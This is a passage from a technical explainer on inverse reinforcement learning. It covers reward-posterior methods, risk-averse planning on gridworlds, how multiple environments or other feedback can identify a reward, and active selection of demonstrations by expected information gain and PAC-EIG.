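Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared average-case and risk-averse planning on their 100 random gridworlds. The risk-averse planner maximized the average return in the worst 10% of posterior samples. Scores use the earlier scale, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is the best policy under the true reward.

| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
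|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the true reward | 100 | 64 | −4 |
| ValueWalk, posterior mean | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| QVIRL, posterior mean | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL, posterior mean | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 37 | 27 | 14 |

*ValueWalk's samples define the posterior in the last two columns.*

The policy that is best under the true reward scores poorly under the posterior because it crosses states that the demonstrations did not cover. An observer could not know from these data that those states were safe. ValueWalk's policies lose 25 points on the true reward because this information is missing, and a more accurate sampler would not recover those points.

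The posterior averages above 100 are partly a result of the scale, which divides by the gap between the best and random policies under the true reward. Worlds where that gap is small can inflate the average.

Caution helped little here. With ValueWalk, it raised the worst-case average by 2 points and lowered the overall average by 4. With QVIRL, it raised the worst-case average by less than 1 point and lowered the overall average by 17, which suggests that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than random behavior, so errors in an approximate posterior can reduce performance more than the remaining ambiguity in the reward does.

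### What evidence could replace the prior?

More computation on the same data cannot help when the data do not determine the decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything an algorithm computes from an ambiguous object retains that ambiguity. Resolving the decision requires a different kind of observation, and the right kind depends on which direction of the reward is unidentified.

Demonstrations from new starting states would help identify more of the reward in the gridworlds, because they would show choices in places the demonstrator had not visited. They would not help identify shaping, because it cancels in every state.

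A second environment or discount factor can resolve shaping. In the earlier notation, the policy π₁ gives the reward as (1/β) log π₁ + M₁v₁ for some unknown state values v₁. If a soft-optimal demonstrator with the same reward follows π₂ under different conditions, the two formulas must agree:

$$M_1 v_1 - M_2 v_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1\right).$$

With 100 states and 5 actions, this gives 500 equations for 200 unknown values. Cao and colleagues require that the two sets of conditions differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a test that an analyst can run before collecting any demonstrations. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by placing M₁ and M₂ side by side has a rank one less than the number of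 unknowns, which here means a rank of 199.

Changing only the discount factor is sometimes enough to make the two rewards lead to different behavior. In the two-state example, a Boltzmann demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 and a beta of 1 would choose "go" 62% of the time under the original reward and 10% under the shaped one. Using this to identify the reward may be hard in practice, because it requires two people who differ in patience but have exactly the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person adapt as the environment changes over time.

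Passing the test does not guarantee a precise estimate of the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Adding a second, almost identical environment therefore turns an unidentified direction into a weakly identified one.

Some directions stay unidentified no matter how many environments the demonstrations cover. Rolland and colleagues prove this for variables that the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather in the earlier example. This need not matter for decisions. In their simulations of a gridworld where random wind pushes the agent around, the reward stayed unidentified however many demonstrators they observed. But after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, every reward compatible with the demonstrations gave an optimal policy for any other wind pattern.

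They also give an exact condition for this kind of transfer. Any reward compatible with the demonstrations will work in a new environment if a demonstrator there would add no further information about the reward. In a model of corporate investment, a change in volatility met this condition even though the reward was not fully identified (the rank was 552, and full identification required 799). When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the demonstrations identified it exactly.

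An experimenter who can design environments needs surprisingly few. Amin and Singh consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and give the following procedure:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which state of each pair to remain in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by binary search, for all states at once.

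With 100 states, about 21 environments determine every reward to within 1% of the full range, up to scale and a constant shift. Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also test mazes in which the experimenter can only place walls. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 settles at y, four steps away, instead of x, eleven steps away, then y must be worth at least 21% (0.8⁷) as much as x, because x is seven steps farther. With a single maze, even the best of the settings they tried left the estimate of some reward off by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

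Other kinds of feedback can identify directions that no demonstration can. The commuter always gets coffee before choosing a train, but could say whether they prefer a morning with coffee or a morning ten minutes shorter without it. A few such comparisons would bound the coffee's value in minutes. Comparing short pieces of behavior can also resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, provided people judge only the piece they see. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, their answers reflect Q-values, and the ambiguity remains.

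### Which demonstration should the observer request?

When demonstrations are hard to collect, asking about whatever is most uncertain can waste them, because more demonstrations may not reduce that uncertainty. After a thousand trips, the value of the coffee would be the most uncertain part of the reward, and another thousand trips would provide no information about it.

Expected information gain avoids this mistake. For a demonstration τ that the observer might request, it is

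$$I(\tau; R) = H(\tau) - \mathbb{E}_R\left[H(\tau \mid R)\right].$$

H(τ), the entropy of the demonstration, measures how unpredictable the demonstration is to the observer. The second term is the entropy that would remain if the observer knew the reward, which comes from the demonstrator's own randomness. In the jail gridworld, where the unpredictability of actions misled one method, the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero. Because the likelihood depends only on the identified part φ, the gain about the whole reward equals the gain about φ, and unidentified directions add nothing to it, however large their variance.

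Bajgar and colleagues (2025) give another example using a method that measures uncertainty about the demonstrator's action probabilities. In one state, the first action is worth 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. In another state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 90% and 2 otherwise. With beta at 2, the uncertainty is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the method queries the first state, even though the best action there is already known. We calculate that if both actions lead to the same future, one observed choice would yield about 0.00015 bits of information in the first state and 0.085 bits in the second, over 500 times as much.

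A planner does not always need more information about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a second criterion, PAC-EIG, which measures information about how much the learned policy loses in each state. It does not count information about the exact penalty for a state the policy already avoids. They prove that using PAC-EIG eventually produces a policy that is close to optimal with high probability, the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators. Their bound on the number of requests is far too loose for planning a study. With 100 states, five actions, a beta of 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion.

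The experiments needed far fewer requests. In 10-by-10 gridworlds with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the policy visits often reached zero loss within 50 single-action requests. Criteria without this weighting, including information gain about the reward, did worse. In 8-by-8 gridworlds where the agent could start anywhere, choosing requests to learn about the reward worked about as well as choosing them to learn about the policy's losses. An older method, which requests actions in states where the policy risks the largest loss, did about as well as both.

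Choosing which demonstrations to request also requires a good posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used information gain to choose up to 30 demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In the Lunar Lander simulation, which is too large for ValueWalk, using QVIRL with either of two criteria for choosing demonstrations clearly beat requesting them at random.

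The observer can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. If the intended environment differs from the current one, the observer can calculate how much each request would reveal about the best action in the intended environment. In the two-state example, once the observer knows the demonstrator's policy, every request in the original environment has zero gain, and the probability that "go" is best after the swap stays at 49.5%. The observer then needs a demonstration from another environment, a different kind of feedback or a defensible prior.
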